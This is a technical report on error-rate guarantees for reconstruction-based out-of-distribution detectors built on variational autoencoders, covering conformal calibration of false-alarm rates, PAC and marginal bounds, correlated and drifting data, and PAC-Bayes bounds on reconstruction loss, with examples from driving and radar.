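# Theoretical error-rate bounds for reconstruction-based out-of-distribution detectors

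## Reconstruction-error detectors and what a guarantee could mean

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different probability distribution than a machine-learning system's training data. Developers often assume that training, test and run-time data all share one distribution (the "closed-world assumption"), but this assumption tends to fail in deployment. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector built for the European market that encounters a Chinese sign. The safety case for a vehicle that uses such a detector (the documented argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe) covers only a specified operating domain, so there must be a way to detect when the vehicle leaves that domain.

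One common detector uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it. After training on familiar data, the network should reconstruct familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the detector flags inputs with high reconstruction error. It can err by flagging a familiar input (a false alarm) or by passing an unfamiliar one (a miss). Held-out familiar data are enough to bound the false-alarm rate, but bounding the miss rate also requires either an assumption about the unfamiliar inputs or the network, or samples of what the detector should catch.

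In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the training distribution, P_in. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from some other distribution, P_out, which the builder of the detector usually does not know.

### The variational autoencoder

Kingma and Welling introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE) in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013) as a model of how data arise. They assume that each data point x is generated in two steps. First, a hidden vector z, the latent code, is drawn from a fixed distribution p(z) called the prior, usually a standard Gaussian. Then x is drawn from a distribution p(x | z), which a neural network called the decoder computes. A second network, the encoder, takes x and outputs a distribution q(z | x) over the codes that could have produced it. This distribution is usually a Gaussian with a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate, whereas an ordinary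 autoencoder maps x to a single code.

Ideally, training would make the probability p(x) of the training data as high as possible. That requires an integral over all codes, which is intractable for a neural decoder. Training therefore maximises a lower bound on log p(x), the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The expectation is over codes z drawn from q(z | x). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. The inequality holds because the gap between its two sides is also a KL divergence, between the encoder's q(z | x) and the true distribution of codes given x.

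The expectation is the reconstruction term. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) shows that if the decoder outputs a Gaussian centred at g(z) with fixed variance τ², this term equals −E‖x − g(z)‖² / (2τ²) plus a constant. Maximising it therefore minimises the average squared reconstruction error. The KL term pulls the encoder's distribution over codes for each input towards the prior. Without it, the encoder could shrink these distributions to points, and the VAE would become an ordinary autoencoder.

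The KL term and the reconstruction error trade off against each other. Park, Adosoglou and Pardalos (2020), in *Interpreting Rate-Distortion of Variational Autoencoder and Using Model Uncertainty for Anomaly Detection*, interpret this as lossy compression, where the KL term is the rate, or how much the code retains about the input, and the reconstruction error is the distortion. If the KL term is zero for every training point, the code carries no information about which input produced it. A trained VAE falls between that extreme and perfect reconstruction, so it reconstructs even familiar inputs with some error, and the detector needs a rule for how much error is too much.

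### From reconstruction to alarm

Write f(x) for the code that the encoder assigns to x, for instance the mean of its cloud, and g for the decoder. The score is

s(x) = ‖x − g(f(x))‖

and the detector raises an alarm when s(x) > t, for a threshold t. Taking the mean of the cloud keeps the score deterministic. A detector that samples the code instead gives the same input different scores on different runs, and any statement about its error rates has to include that extra randomness. Some authors square the distance, which changes nothing once t is squared too.

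*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) gives the standard reason to expect this score to pick out unfamiliar inputs. A network could achieve zero error by copying every input unchanged, without learning anything, so designers restrict it, typically by giving the code far fewer dimensions than the input. To reconstruct well through that bottleneck, the network has to exploit regularities in the training data, so it should reconstruct inputs without those regularities poorly. This reasoning is far from a proof. Park and colleagues remark that the method works in practice but "lacks its theoretical foundations", and Bouman and Heskes (2025) show in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that the expectation can fail outright.

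A VAE is a probability model, so a detector could skip reconstruction and flag inputs with low p(x), but this can fail because generative models sometimes assign *higher* likelihood to OOD inputs than to in-distribution ones. *Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) addresses this problem and reports that many of the proposed fixes fail on VAEs.

In *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability*, An and Cho (2015) proposed a detector that draws several codes for x, has the decoder output a mean and a variance for each, and averages the probability that these assign to x. They argued that this makes the threshold more objective, because "a 1% probability is always a 1%". This is wrong for continuous data, where the decoder outputs a density that changes with the units of x and can exceed one. Even with binary data, the probability the decoder gives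 to x is different from the probability that an alarm on x is mistaken. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) likewise cautions against treating plain reconstruction error as a calibrated probability of abnormality. Error rates have to come from how the score is distributed over inputs.

### False positives, false negatives and the blind set

From here on, "positive" means "flagged as OOD". The false-positive rate (FPR) and the false-negative rate (FNR) at threshold t are

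FPR(t) = P_in(s(x) > t)

FNR(t) = P_out(s(x) ≤ t)

The FPR is also called the false-alarm rate and the FNR the miss rate.

Many papers treat ID as the positive class, the reverse of the convention here. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) defines "FPR at 95% TPR" (true-positive rate) as the probability of accepting an OOD image when the detector accepts 95% of ID images. In this report's terms, that is the FNR at the threshold where the FPR is 5%. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses the same convention as the 2017 paper.

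Other papers mix the two conventions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) defines its rates with OOD as positive but uses "FPR95" for the fraction of OOD inputs accepted as ID. According to the paper, some studies instead fix the detection rate on OOD inputs at 95% and report the fraction of ID inputs rejected. "FPR95" can therefore mean either a miss rate or a false-alarm rate. The medical-imaging benchmark *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) treats OOD as positive and reports the FPR "when 95 % of the ID data is correctly classified". Taken literally, this definition would give every detector an FPR of 5%.

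Raising t can only remove alarms, so the FPR cannot rise and the FNR cannot fall. Suppose the score is |u|, where u measures how far an input deviates from what the network can reproduce. Let u follow a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 for ID inputs and 3 for OOD inputs. At t = 1.96, the FPR is 5% and the FNR is about 15%. At t = 2.58, the FPR drops to 1% and the FNR climbs to about 34%. Keeping both rates low is difficult, but a low FPR alone is easy to achieve. As *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* points out, one could simply draw a boundary loose enough to enclose all the normal data.

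A single set determines both rates. Define the blind set as

B_t = {x : s(x) ≤ t}

that is, every input, familiar or not, that the detector lets through. Then FNR(t) = P_out(B_t) and FPR(t) = 1 − P_in(B_t). With the network and the threshold fixed, B_t is a fixed region of input space with nothing random about it. All the uncertainty about misses lies in how much probability P_out puts there. In the worked case, keep the detector and the ID data exactly as they were, with t = 1.96, and move the OOD mean from 3 to 1. The FNR goes from 15% to about 83%, and the FPR is still 5%.

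### Three kinds of guarantee

"The false-alarm rate is at most 5%" can mean different things, depending on what the rate is averaged over. Suppose the builder computes the threshold from a calibration set C of held-out ID inputs. A different calibration set would have given a different threshold, so the threshold, now written T, is random, and so is FPR(T).

A *marginal* guarantee bounds the average over calibration sets:

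E[FPR(T)] ≤ α

with the expectation over draws of C. Equivalently, if one draws both a calibration set and a new ID input, the chance of a false alarm is at most α. Conformal thresholds come with a guarantee of this kind, and *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) applies the conformal approach to VAE reconstructions. The guarantee has premises. For one conformal graph detector, Cai and colleagues list two: the builder must learn the scoring rule independently of the calibration and test data, and the ID calibration and test inputs must be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would leave their joint probability unchanged. What the marginal statement leaves open is the detector actually in hand. An average of 5% is compatible with half of all calibration sets giving an FPR of 1% and the other half 9%.

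A PAC guarantee ("probably approximately correct") addresses that detector:

P(FPR(T) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where the probability is over the draw of C. Except in a fraction δ of unlucky draws, the detector that results has an FPR of at most ε, and it keeps that FPR for as long as ID inputs go on coming from P_in. The calibration set alone does not reveal whether it was one of the unlucky ones.

A PAC guarantee implies a marginal one with α = ε + δ, because no rate exceeds 1. A marginal guarantee also implies a PAC one, by Markov's inequality, but the bound is weak. For example, an average FPR of 5% implies only that at most 10% of calibration sets give an FPR of 50% or more. A better PAC bound needs more information about how T was chosen.

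A *certificate* involves no distribution at all. It concerns one input x and a radius r, and it might read:

s(x′) > t for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

Detectors certified against adversarial changes, which are small alterations chosen to fool the detector, offer guarantees of this form. Each guarantee holds in the worst case for any x′ within distance r of x, wherever x′ came from, but does not cover inputs farther away. The certificates do not depend on P_out, but turning them into a miss rate would require knowing how much of P_out falls inside the certified regions, and P_out is unknown.

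Marginal and PAC statements can also concern the FNR, with samples from P_out in place of the ID calibration set.

### Rare inputs and the wrong conditional probability

The miss rate is P(accepted | OOD). An operator may care more about P(OOD | accepted), the chance that an input the detector let through is unfamiliar after all. It is easy to slide from one to the other, and they can differ by orders of magnitude. If a fraction π of all inputs is OOD, Bayes' rule gives

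P(OOD | accepted) = π·FNR / (π·FNR + (1 − π)(1 − FPR))

Suppose 1,000 of a million inputs are OOD (π = 0.1%), and a detector has an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 40%.

| | Accepted | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| ID | 949,050 | 49,950 | 999,000 |
| Total | 949,450 | 50,550 | 1,000,000 |

The detector misses 40% of OOD inputs, yet only 400 of the 949,450 inputs it accepts, about 0.04%, are OOD. That percentage is misleading on its own because OOD inputs are rare. Even if the detector never raised an alarm, only 0.1% of accepted inputs would be OOD. The same rarity explains why only about 1.2% of its alarms are genuine.

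If π is raised to one half, the same detector's P(OOD | accepted) rises to about 30%. Bounding this probability therefore requires a bound on π as well as on the FNR. Benchmarks often just assume a value for π. For example, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* defines "detection error" by assuming that ID and OOD images are equally likely in the test set, which doesn't match deployments where OOD inputs are rare.

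### Why a measured AUROC is not a bound

Most papers on OOD detection report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the detection rate, 1 − FNR, against the FPR as the threshold t varies. The AUROC equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, counting ties as half.

The AUROC measures ranking, and an alarm needs a threshold. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, object that standard evaluation pays little attention to where the threshold goes. How much does a given AUROC imply about misses? Call it A and fix the threshold at which the FPR is α. To the left of α the curve is no higher than 1 − FNR, and to the right it is no higher than 1. So A ≤ α(1 − FNR) + (1 − α), which rearranges to

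FNR ≤ (1 − A) / α

With α = 5%, the miss rate is at most 20% when A = 0.99, but when A = 0.95 the bound is 100% and rules nothing out. Weaker detectors can miss most OOD inputs. In a synthetic experiment by Cai and colleagues, one graph detector with an AUROC of 61.1% accepted 91.6% of OOD inputs at a threshold that retained at least 95% of ID inputs.

Even the useful version of this inequality applies only to the OOD distribution used to compute the AUROC. A test set gives an estimate of P_out(B_t) for that distribution, and a larger test set would reduce the sampling error. More test images from the same source provide no information about a different P_out unless some assumption relates the two distributions.

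The difference can be large. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built an OOD test set from the validation set of ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They searched for images whose original label was wrong and kept 655 that show something outside all 1,000 classes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, state-of-the-art supervised detectors had 3.8 times the miss rate they had on NINCO, an earlier OOD set whose makers had also inspected every image. Every combination of classifier and detector that they tried missed at least 51% of the OOD images. These detectors score the outputs and internal features of classifiers, not reconstructions, but the point about test sets applies to any score with a threshold.

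The kind of shift matters as much as its difficulty. Cai and colleagues tested several scores, including a simple density model of the features attached to each node of a graph. Its AUROC was around 80% when the OOD nodes belonged to unseen classes, but close to 50%, no better than guessing, when the shift rewired the connections between nodes and left their features unchanged.

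## Bounding false alarms with held-out familiar data

A builder can put a proved bound on a VAE detector's false-alarm rate if some familiar inputs have played no part in training. Statisticians call the method split conformal calibration, because it splits the familiar data into one part for training and another for setting the threshold. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, credit the theorem behind it to Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders. For a reconstruction-error detector it takes four steps:

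1. Train the VAE on one part of the familiar data, then freeze it, so that the score s is a fixed function.
2. Compute s(x) for each of n held-out ID inputs, the calibration set.
3. Choose a target rate α, sort the n scores, and set t to the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up.
4. In operation, raise an alarm when s(x) > t.

With n = 1,000 and α = 5%, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 950.95, which rounds up to k = 951, so t is the 951st smallest score, or the 50th largest. If α is below 1/(n + 1), k exceeds n, and the only safe choice is never to raise an alarm. A target of 1% therefore needs at least 99 calibration inputs.

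### The rank argument

Take one more ID input and suppose that it and the n calibration inputs are exchangeable, as they are when all of them are independent draws from P_in. Sort all n + 1 scores together, breaking any ties at random. The new score is equally likely to land in each of the n + 1 positions. It can trigger an alarm only if it exceeds at least k calibration scores, which puts it in position k + 1 or higher. There are n + 1 − k such positions, so

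P(false alarm) ≤ (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where the last step uses k ≥ (n + 1)(1 − α). Without ties, the first inequality is an equality and the rate falls short of α by less than 1/(n + 1). In the example it is 50/1,001, just under 5%.

The proof requires the detector only to apply the same scoring rule to every input. It uses no property of the VAE, so the bound holds even if the reconstructions are blurred, the code has too few dimensions, or training stopped too early. It also holds if the detector samples its latent code, as long as it draws fresh noise for each input.

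The "+1" counts the new input, and leaving it out can substantially understate the FPR when n is small. Suppose a builder has ten calibration inputs and flags anything that scores above all of them. A new familiar input is the highest of the eleven with probability 1/11, so the average FPR is about 9%.

The same rule can be written with a p-value:

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1)

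Flagging x when p(x) ≤ α is the same as flagging it when s(x) > t. For an ID input, the probability that p(x) ≤ α is at most α, for any α. The p-value describes how x ranks among familiar inputs. It isn't the probability that x is familiar, which also depends on how common OOD inputs are and how they score.

### What one calibration set delivers

The bound so far is marginal, meaning it averages over calibration sets. A builder usually has only one calibration set and wants to know how far the resulting detector's FPR may be from the average.

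If the scores are continuous and the calibration inputs independent, the distribution of the FPR is known exactly. For each calibration score, the fraction of ID inputs that score higher is uniform between 0 and 1, and these fractions are independent. With the threshold at the 50th largest score, the FPR is the 50th smallest fraction. The ℓ-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, so the FPR follows Beta(50, 951). Its mean is about 5.0% and its standard deviation about 0.7 percentage points. About 90% of calibration sets give an FPR between roughly 3.9% and 6.2%, and about 48% give one above 5%.

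Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked this law on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They split more than 530,000 images into 53 calibration sets of 10,000, set a threshold from each at α = 10%, and measured the FPR on the remaining images. A Beta distribution fitted to the 53 rates had nearly the parameters the theory predicts.

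Low false-alarm rates are harder to calibrate. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) points out that the relative spread of the FPR shrinks only like 1/√(nα). With 1,600 calibration inputs, a 10% target is very unlikely to produce an FPR above 12%, but a 1% target can produce one above 1.5%.

To get a PAC guarantee, the builder moves the threshold up. Let t_ε be the score that a fraction ε of ID inputs exceed. The FPR is above ε exactly when the chosen threshold lies below t_ε, and that happens when at most n − k calibration scores lie above t_ε. Each score lies above it with probability ε, independently of the others, so the count is binomial:

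P(FPR(T) > ε) = P(Bin(n, ε) ≤ n − k) = Σ_{j=0}^{n−k} C(n, j) ε^j (1 − ε)^{n−j}

The builder picks the smallest k for which this sum is at most δ. For n = 1,000 and ε = δ = 5%, k rises from 951 to 962. The detector then has an FPR of at most 5% for at least 95% of calibration sets, and its average FPR drops to 3.9%. This stronger guarantee requires a higher threshold, which lets more OOD inputs through.

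| Calibration inputs | Standard deviation of the FPR at the ordinary 5% threshold | Average FPR once the threshold ensures FPR ≤ 5% with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.1 percentage points | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.7 percentage points | 3.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 percentage points | 4.6% |

This guarantee requires at least 59 calibration inputs. With 59, the threshold is the largest score, and the chance that all 59 scores lie below t_ε is 0.95^59, just under 5%. Guaranteeing an FPR of at most 1% at the same confidence requires at least 299 inputs.

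### Choosing the threshold late, and testing many inputs

The binomial bound holds for a single k fixed in advance. An engineer who chooses the threshold t after plotting the empirical false-alarm rate against it needs a bound that holds for every threshold at once. To construct one, Bates and colleagues find numbers b_1 ≤ b_2 ≤ … ≤ b_n such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the i-th smallest of n uniform random numbers is at most b_i for every i simultaneously. They then replace each p-value i/(n + 1) with b_i. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set, the corrected p-values are valid at every level simultaneously, a property they call calibration-conditional validity.

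There are many ways to choose the b_i, and they differ in where they are tight. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality adds the same amount to every p-value, about 0.04 for n = 1,000 and δ = 10%. That is too large for the small p-values, which are the only ones that trigger alarms. Bates and colleagues prefer a correction based on a generalised Simes inequality, which is tight for small p-values and loose for large ones. It raises the smallest possible p-value from about 0.001 to 0.0046, and a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038. On OpenOOD, a standard benchmark for image detectors, Novello and colleagues found that being 99% sure of not understating the FPR lowered the reported AUROC by roughly one or two points.

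In the earlier example of a million inputs, a detector with a 5% FPR raised about 50,000 false alarms, and only 1.2% of its alarms were genuine. An operator screening a large batch might therefore prefer to bound the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. The usual tool is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the m p-values in the batch, finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest is at most rα/m, and flags the inputs with the r smallest p-values.

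Conformal p-values from one calibration set are not independent, since a set with unusually low scores makes all of them too small. Bates and colleagues prove that, under this kind of positive dependence, Benjamini–Hochberg still keeps the FDR below α on average over calibration sets. The dependence does invalidate Fisher's combination test, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values to decide whether a batch contains any outlier. The correlation between two p-values is tiny (for ID inputs, 1/(n + 2) after any transformation), but its effect accumulates over the batch. With three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs, a nominal 5% chance of a false alarm for the batch becomes 20.5%. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, it is 71.7% or more. Bates and colleagues also give a corrected version of Fisher's test.

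Even where the FDR bound holds, a small calibration set may leave the procedure unable to flag anything. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a million inputs with 1,000 OOD, a perfect score ranks every OOD input above every familiar one. With 1,000 calibration inputs, no p-value can be below 1/1,001. At α = 10%, Benjamini–Hochberg can flag inputs with that minimum p-value only if about 10,000 inputs in the batch have it. Only around 2,000 will, consisting of the OOD inputs and about as many familiar ones that happen to score above every calibration input. The procedure will therefore almost always flag nothing. This perfect detector needs roughly 9,000 calibration inputs before it can start to flag anything.

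Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, implement most of these methods in a software package called nonconform. The package can wrap an already trained detector, which suits a VAE that takes a lot of compute to retrain. They demonstrate it on space-shuttle readings using an isolation forest, a collection of random decision trees. With 1,000 calibration points and a target FDR of 20%, the realised FDR was 18% and the detector found 99% of the anomalies. The calibration code would be the same for a VAE.

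### VAE detectors for driving and radar

Feiyang Cai and Xenofon Koutsoukos built a VAE detector for a simulated car in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. The car has an emergency brake, and a neural network estimates the distance to a stopped vehicle from camera images. They trained the network and the VAE on 8,160 images with light rain and used another 2,040 for calibration. Heavier rain counts as OOD, and in one simulation it made the network's distance estimates so inaccurate that the car crashed.

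The camera delivers 20 frames a second, so flagging each frame at α = 5% would mean about one false alarm per second. They therefore combine evidence. For each frame the detector draws N codes from the encoder's distribution, decodes them all, and computes a p-value for each reconstruction. It combines the N p-values into

M = ∫₀¹ ∏_{k=1}^{N} a·p_k^{a−1} da

which becomes large when many of them are small. M is a martingale value: if the p-values are independent and uniform, it behaves like the wealth of a gambler in a fair game who started with 1, so it averages 1 and exceeds any level c with probability at most 1/c. The product runs over reconstructions of a single frame. To connect successive frames, the detector keeps a running sum S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log M_{t−1} − d), where d is a fixed allowance, and raises an alarm when S_t passes a set level.

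In tests of six parameter settings on 200 simulated episodes, the detector raised either zero or two false alarms in the 108 episodes with familiar rain, depending on the setting, and missed none of the 92 episodes with heavy rain. The average detection delay was between 17.6 and 19.8 frames, or just under a second.

These are good results, but no conformal guarantee supports them. Cai and Koutsoukos argue that the N p-values are independent and uniform because the N codes are independent draws. The codes are independent *given the frame*, but all N reconstructions share that frame. If the VAE reconstructs a familiar frame badly, all N p-values are small together. Suppose the N errors are nearly equal, with N = 10, and the frame is at the 1% level. Then M is about 200 million. If the p-values were independent and uniform, M would get that large with probability below one in 100 million, yet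 one familiar frame in a hundred is at least this unusual. Something similar happened in their own data, where a speed-limit sign that the VAE could not reconstruct well lowered the p-values on a familiar road.

The alarm level and the allowance also came from a search for settings with a delay under 25 frames, so the false-alarm rate is measured. If the parameters had been fixed beforehand and the episodes were independent, zero false alarms in 108 episodes would put the rate per episode below about 2.7% with 95% confidence.

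In a second experiment, the detector flagged all 105 episodes in which painted lines on the road were meant to hijack a self-driving controller. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression*, Cai, Li and Koutsoukos (2020) later merged the distance estimator into the VAE but kept the same martingale and independence argument.

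Radar engineers have long designed detectors around a fixed false-alarm probability, so a calibrated VAE fits easily into their practice. In *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs*, Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026) trained a VAE on radar returns that contain only sea clutter and noise, so it should reconstruct a small boat badly. They set the threshold at the empirical 99% quantile of the squared reconstruction error on separate target-free data, to target a false-alarm probability of 1%. This omits the "+1", which can raise the average FPR by at most 1/(n + 1), a negligible amount for a large calibration set.

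By the DKW inequality, the error in the false-alarm rate shrinks like 1/√n. To be 95% sure that the rate lies within 0.1 percentage points of 1%, DKW requires about 1.8 million independent calibration returns, while the Beta distribution gives the same assurance for a single threshold with about 38,000. Neither figure applies directly to sea clutter, because neighbouring returns are correlated.

All tests aimed for a 1% false-alarm rate. On simulated clutter with heavy tails and added noise, the VAE could detect targets 2 to 3 decibels weaker than a standard adaptive detector could. On real recordings from the South African coast, the raw VAE did worse than the standard detector, but it became useful after the team normalised each return by the statistics of its neighbours. On one recording, combining the normalised VAE with the standard detector gained 1 to 2 decibels.

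### Correlated frames

Frames from one drive resemble each other much more than frames from different drives, so they are not exchangeable with the frames of a new drive. Suppose that 1,000 calibration frames come from ten drives of 100 frames each and, as an extreme case, that all frames of a drive have the same score. The 951st smallest score then belongs to the highest-scoring of the ten drives. A new drive scores higher than that with probability 1/11, so the average FPR is 9.1% instead of 5%. Worse, when this happens, every frame of the new drive is a false alarm.

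If the drives themselves are exchangeable, the builder can calibrate on drives by scoring each one by its worst frame. The rank argument then bounds the chance that a new drive contains any false alarm. But n falls from 1,000 to 10, so the builder cannot set a target below 1/11.

Cai and Koutsoukos had the same difficulty with a second detector, which uses no reconstructions and produces one score per frame. In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, they observe that a martingale over a long run of correlated frames keeps growing even on familiar roads. They therefore use a short sliding window and assume that frames within it differ only by random disturbances. There is also theory for dependent data. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof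 by Oliveira and co-workers that split conformal calibration remains valid for many non-exchangeable processes, with a penalty added to the error rate.

### Contaminated calibration data

If some of the supposedly familiar calibration inputs are OOD, the false alarm rate can rise only by a limited amount. Suppose a random fraction c of the calibration inputs comes from another distribution. Then α bounds the alarm rate on the mixture, and familiar inputs make up a share 1 − c of it, so the average FPR is at most α/(1 − c). For example, 20% contamination raises a 5% bound to 6.25%. If an adversary replaces m calibration inputs of their choice, the threshold drops by at most m ranks, which adds at most m/(n + 1) to the average FPR.

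High-scoring contaminants cause missed anomalies rather than false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 calibration inputs are anomalies that score above all the familiar ones, a threshold set at the 50th largest score is an anomaly's score. The FPR falls almost to zero, and the detector misses any anomaly that scores no higher than the threshold. The false-alarm guarantee does not reveal this problem. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues, who calibrate an alarm that detects tampering with pedestrian counters, assume a calibration period free of attacks and concede that the assumption is "not verifiable".

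### Harmless drift

A harmless change in the mix of familiar inputs can raise the false-positive rate (FPR). Suppose that 90% of calibration images show daylight and 10% show night, and that the detector falsely flags 3.3% of day images and 20% of night images, for an overall FPR of 5%. If the vehicle then drives half its hours at night, the FPR rises to 11.7%.

When the change affects only how often each kind of familiar input occurs, weighting can correct the threshold. In the method Hennhöfer and colleagues describe, each calibration score is weighted by how common its kind of input is in deployment relative to calibration. Here night images get a weight of 5 and day images about 0.56. With the correct weights, the marginal bound holds again for a single test. Weighting reduces precision, however. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the 1,000 weighted images are equivalent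 to only about 360 unweighted ones. The builder also normally has to estimate the weights, which removes the exact guarantee. Weighting also removes the FDR guarantee for plain Benjamini–Hochberg, and a special procedure is needed to replace it. Weighting cannot help with conditions that the calibration set lacks altogether, because a set of only daylight images, for example, contains no information about how night images score.

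Another repair adjusts the threshold as the stream goes on. Adaptive conformal inference replaces the fixed α by a working level α_t and updates it after each input:

α_{t+1} = α_t + ρ(α − err_t)

where ρ is a step size and err_t is 1 if there was an alarm and 0 otherwise. Too many alarms lower α_t and so raise the threshold. Summing the updates over T steps shows that the average of err_t differs from α by (α_1 − α_{T+1})/(ρT), which vanishes as T grows because α_t stays bounded. This works for any sequence of inputs, but it is a statement about the long run, with no guarantee for any single moment.

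Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues compared the fixed and adaptive rules on hourly pedestrian counts in Melbourne, using a score based on a model of the street network instead of a VAE. They calibrated on the second half of 2022 and tested on the following two years, without attacks. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%, the fixed conformal threshold gave 2.4% and the adaptive one 1.1%. They also ran both rules on data from the pandemic, when counts fell by an order of magnitude. The fixed threshold flagged 68% of hours in the first month and 27% over the whole period, compared with 42% and 6% for the adaptive one.

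The adaptive rule has a serious drawback for OOD detection. In this version, err_t counts *every* alarm as an error because nobody tells the system which alarms were false. A persistent, dangerous change would therefore raise the threshold, as the pandemic did, until the detector largely stopped reacting to it. Feeding back only confirmed false alarms would avoid this, but someone would have to investigate the alarms.

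A builder may instead want to detect when exchangeability fails. Hennhöfer and colleagues include martingales that do this by running over a stream of p-values. If a nonnegative martingale starts at 1 and the alarm is set at 100, Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever raising an alarm to at most 1% while the stream stays exchangeable. The researchers caution that this guarantee requires each p-value to be valid given the earlier ones, which p-values from one fixed calibration set need not be. An unlucky calibration set keeps producing small p-values too often, so evidence against exchangeability accumulates even when the incoming data have not changed.

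### Reusing the training data

A VAE usually reconstructs its training images better than new ones from the same source, so calibrating on training images sets the threshold too low. A network that has memorised its training set would have a threshold near zero and flag nearly every new familiar input. The rank argument fails because the VAE was fitted to the training images but not to the new one, so their scores are not exchangeable. Less obvious reuse also breaks the argument, such as choosing between several VAEs by their performance on the calibration set. Hennhöfer and colleagues also warn against several common detectors whose scoring rule changes after training.

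If data are too scarce to set some aside, the builder can divide them into K parts and train K networks, each on all parts but one. Every input then gets a score from a network that was not trained on it. Hennhöfer and colleagues implement this cross-conformal method and a bootstrap variant. These methods give finer p-values from the same data, but their guarantees are weaker than the exact one for a clean split, and in some versions depend on the K networks behaving alike. For a large VAE, collecting another thousand familiar images may be easier than training K times. A bound on the mean training loss does not by itself supply a threshold.

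### A valid bound with a useless detector

If the score is 7 for every input, then every calibration score is 7, the threshold is 7, and no input exceeds it. The FPR is 0%, which meets any target, but the miss rate is 100%.

The rank argument also applies when the score is a random number unrelated to the input, so the average FPR is still at most 5%. But OOD inputs get their scores from the same random source, so the detector flags them just as rarely and misses at least 95% of them. Angelopoulos and Bates make the same point about conformal prediction in general: if the score is random noise, the guarantee still holds but the output is useless. A score can be worse than noise if a VAE reconstructs some kind of OOD input better than its familiar inputs. The miss rate for that kind can then reach 100%, even with the FPR calibrated to exactly 5%.

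## Whether bounds on reconstruction loss bound false alarms

Conformal calibration works even if the VAE reconstructs badly. Learning theorists have also proved upper bounds on the expected reconstruction loss for new ID inputs. These bounds imply bounds on the FPR, because if the average loss on ID inputs is low, only a limited share of them can score above a given threshold. The implied bounds are much weaker than those from calibration, but a related method can help a builder who has no data to set aside for calibration.

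### A theorem about the mean loss

PAC-Bayes theory bounds the expected loss of a randomly drawn predictor by its loss on a sample plus a penalty. The penalty grows with the KL divergence between the distribution the predictor is drawn from and a prior chosen before seeing the data. A VAE also draws its latent code at random and has a prior over it. Mbacke, Clerc and Germain (2023) use this similarity in *Statistical Guarantees for Variational Autoencoders using PAC-Bayesian Theory* to prove the following theorem.

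Fix a decoder g, a number λ > 0 and a failure probability δ, then draw n inputs x_1, …, x_n independently from P_in. Let Δ be the largest distance between two possible inputs. Let L_enc and L_dec be the Lipschitz constants of the encoder and decoder, meaning the largest factor by which each can stretch the distance between two of its inputs. (The encoder's output here is the list of means and standard deviations for the code.) With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, every encoder satisfies

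E‖x − g(z)‖ ≤ R + (1/λ) Σ_i KL(q(z | x_i) ‖ p(z)) + L_enc·L_dec·Δ + λΔ²/(8n) + (1/λ) log(1/δ)

On the left, x is a new input from P_in and z is a code drawn from q(z | x). On the right, R is the average of the same loss over the n sample inputs. The first two terms on the right are essentially the VAE's training objective, with the standard weighting when λ = n.

Mbacke and colleagues computed the bound for a toy dataset of points in the plane, clustered around (−1, 0) and (1, 0). They trained VAEs with both Lipschitz constants set to 2 and evaluated the bound on 20,000 separate validation points. With λ = n, the terms were:

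| Term | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| R | Average reconstruction error on the sample | 0.36 |
| (1/λ) Σ KL | How far the encoder's distributions over codes are from the prior | 1.86 |
| L_enc·L_dec·Δ | The cost of encoding a new input instead of reusing the sample's codes | 10.67 |
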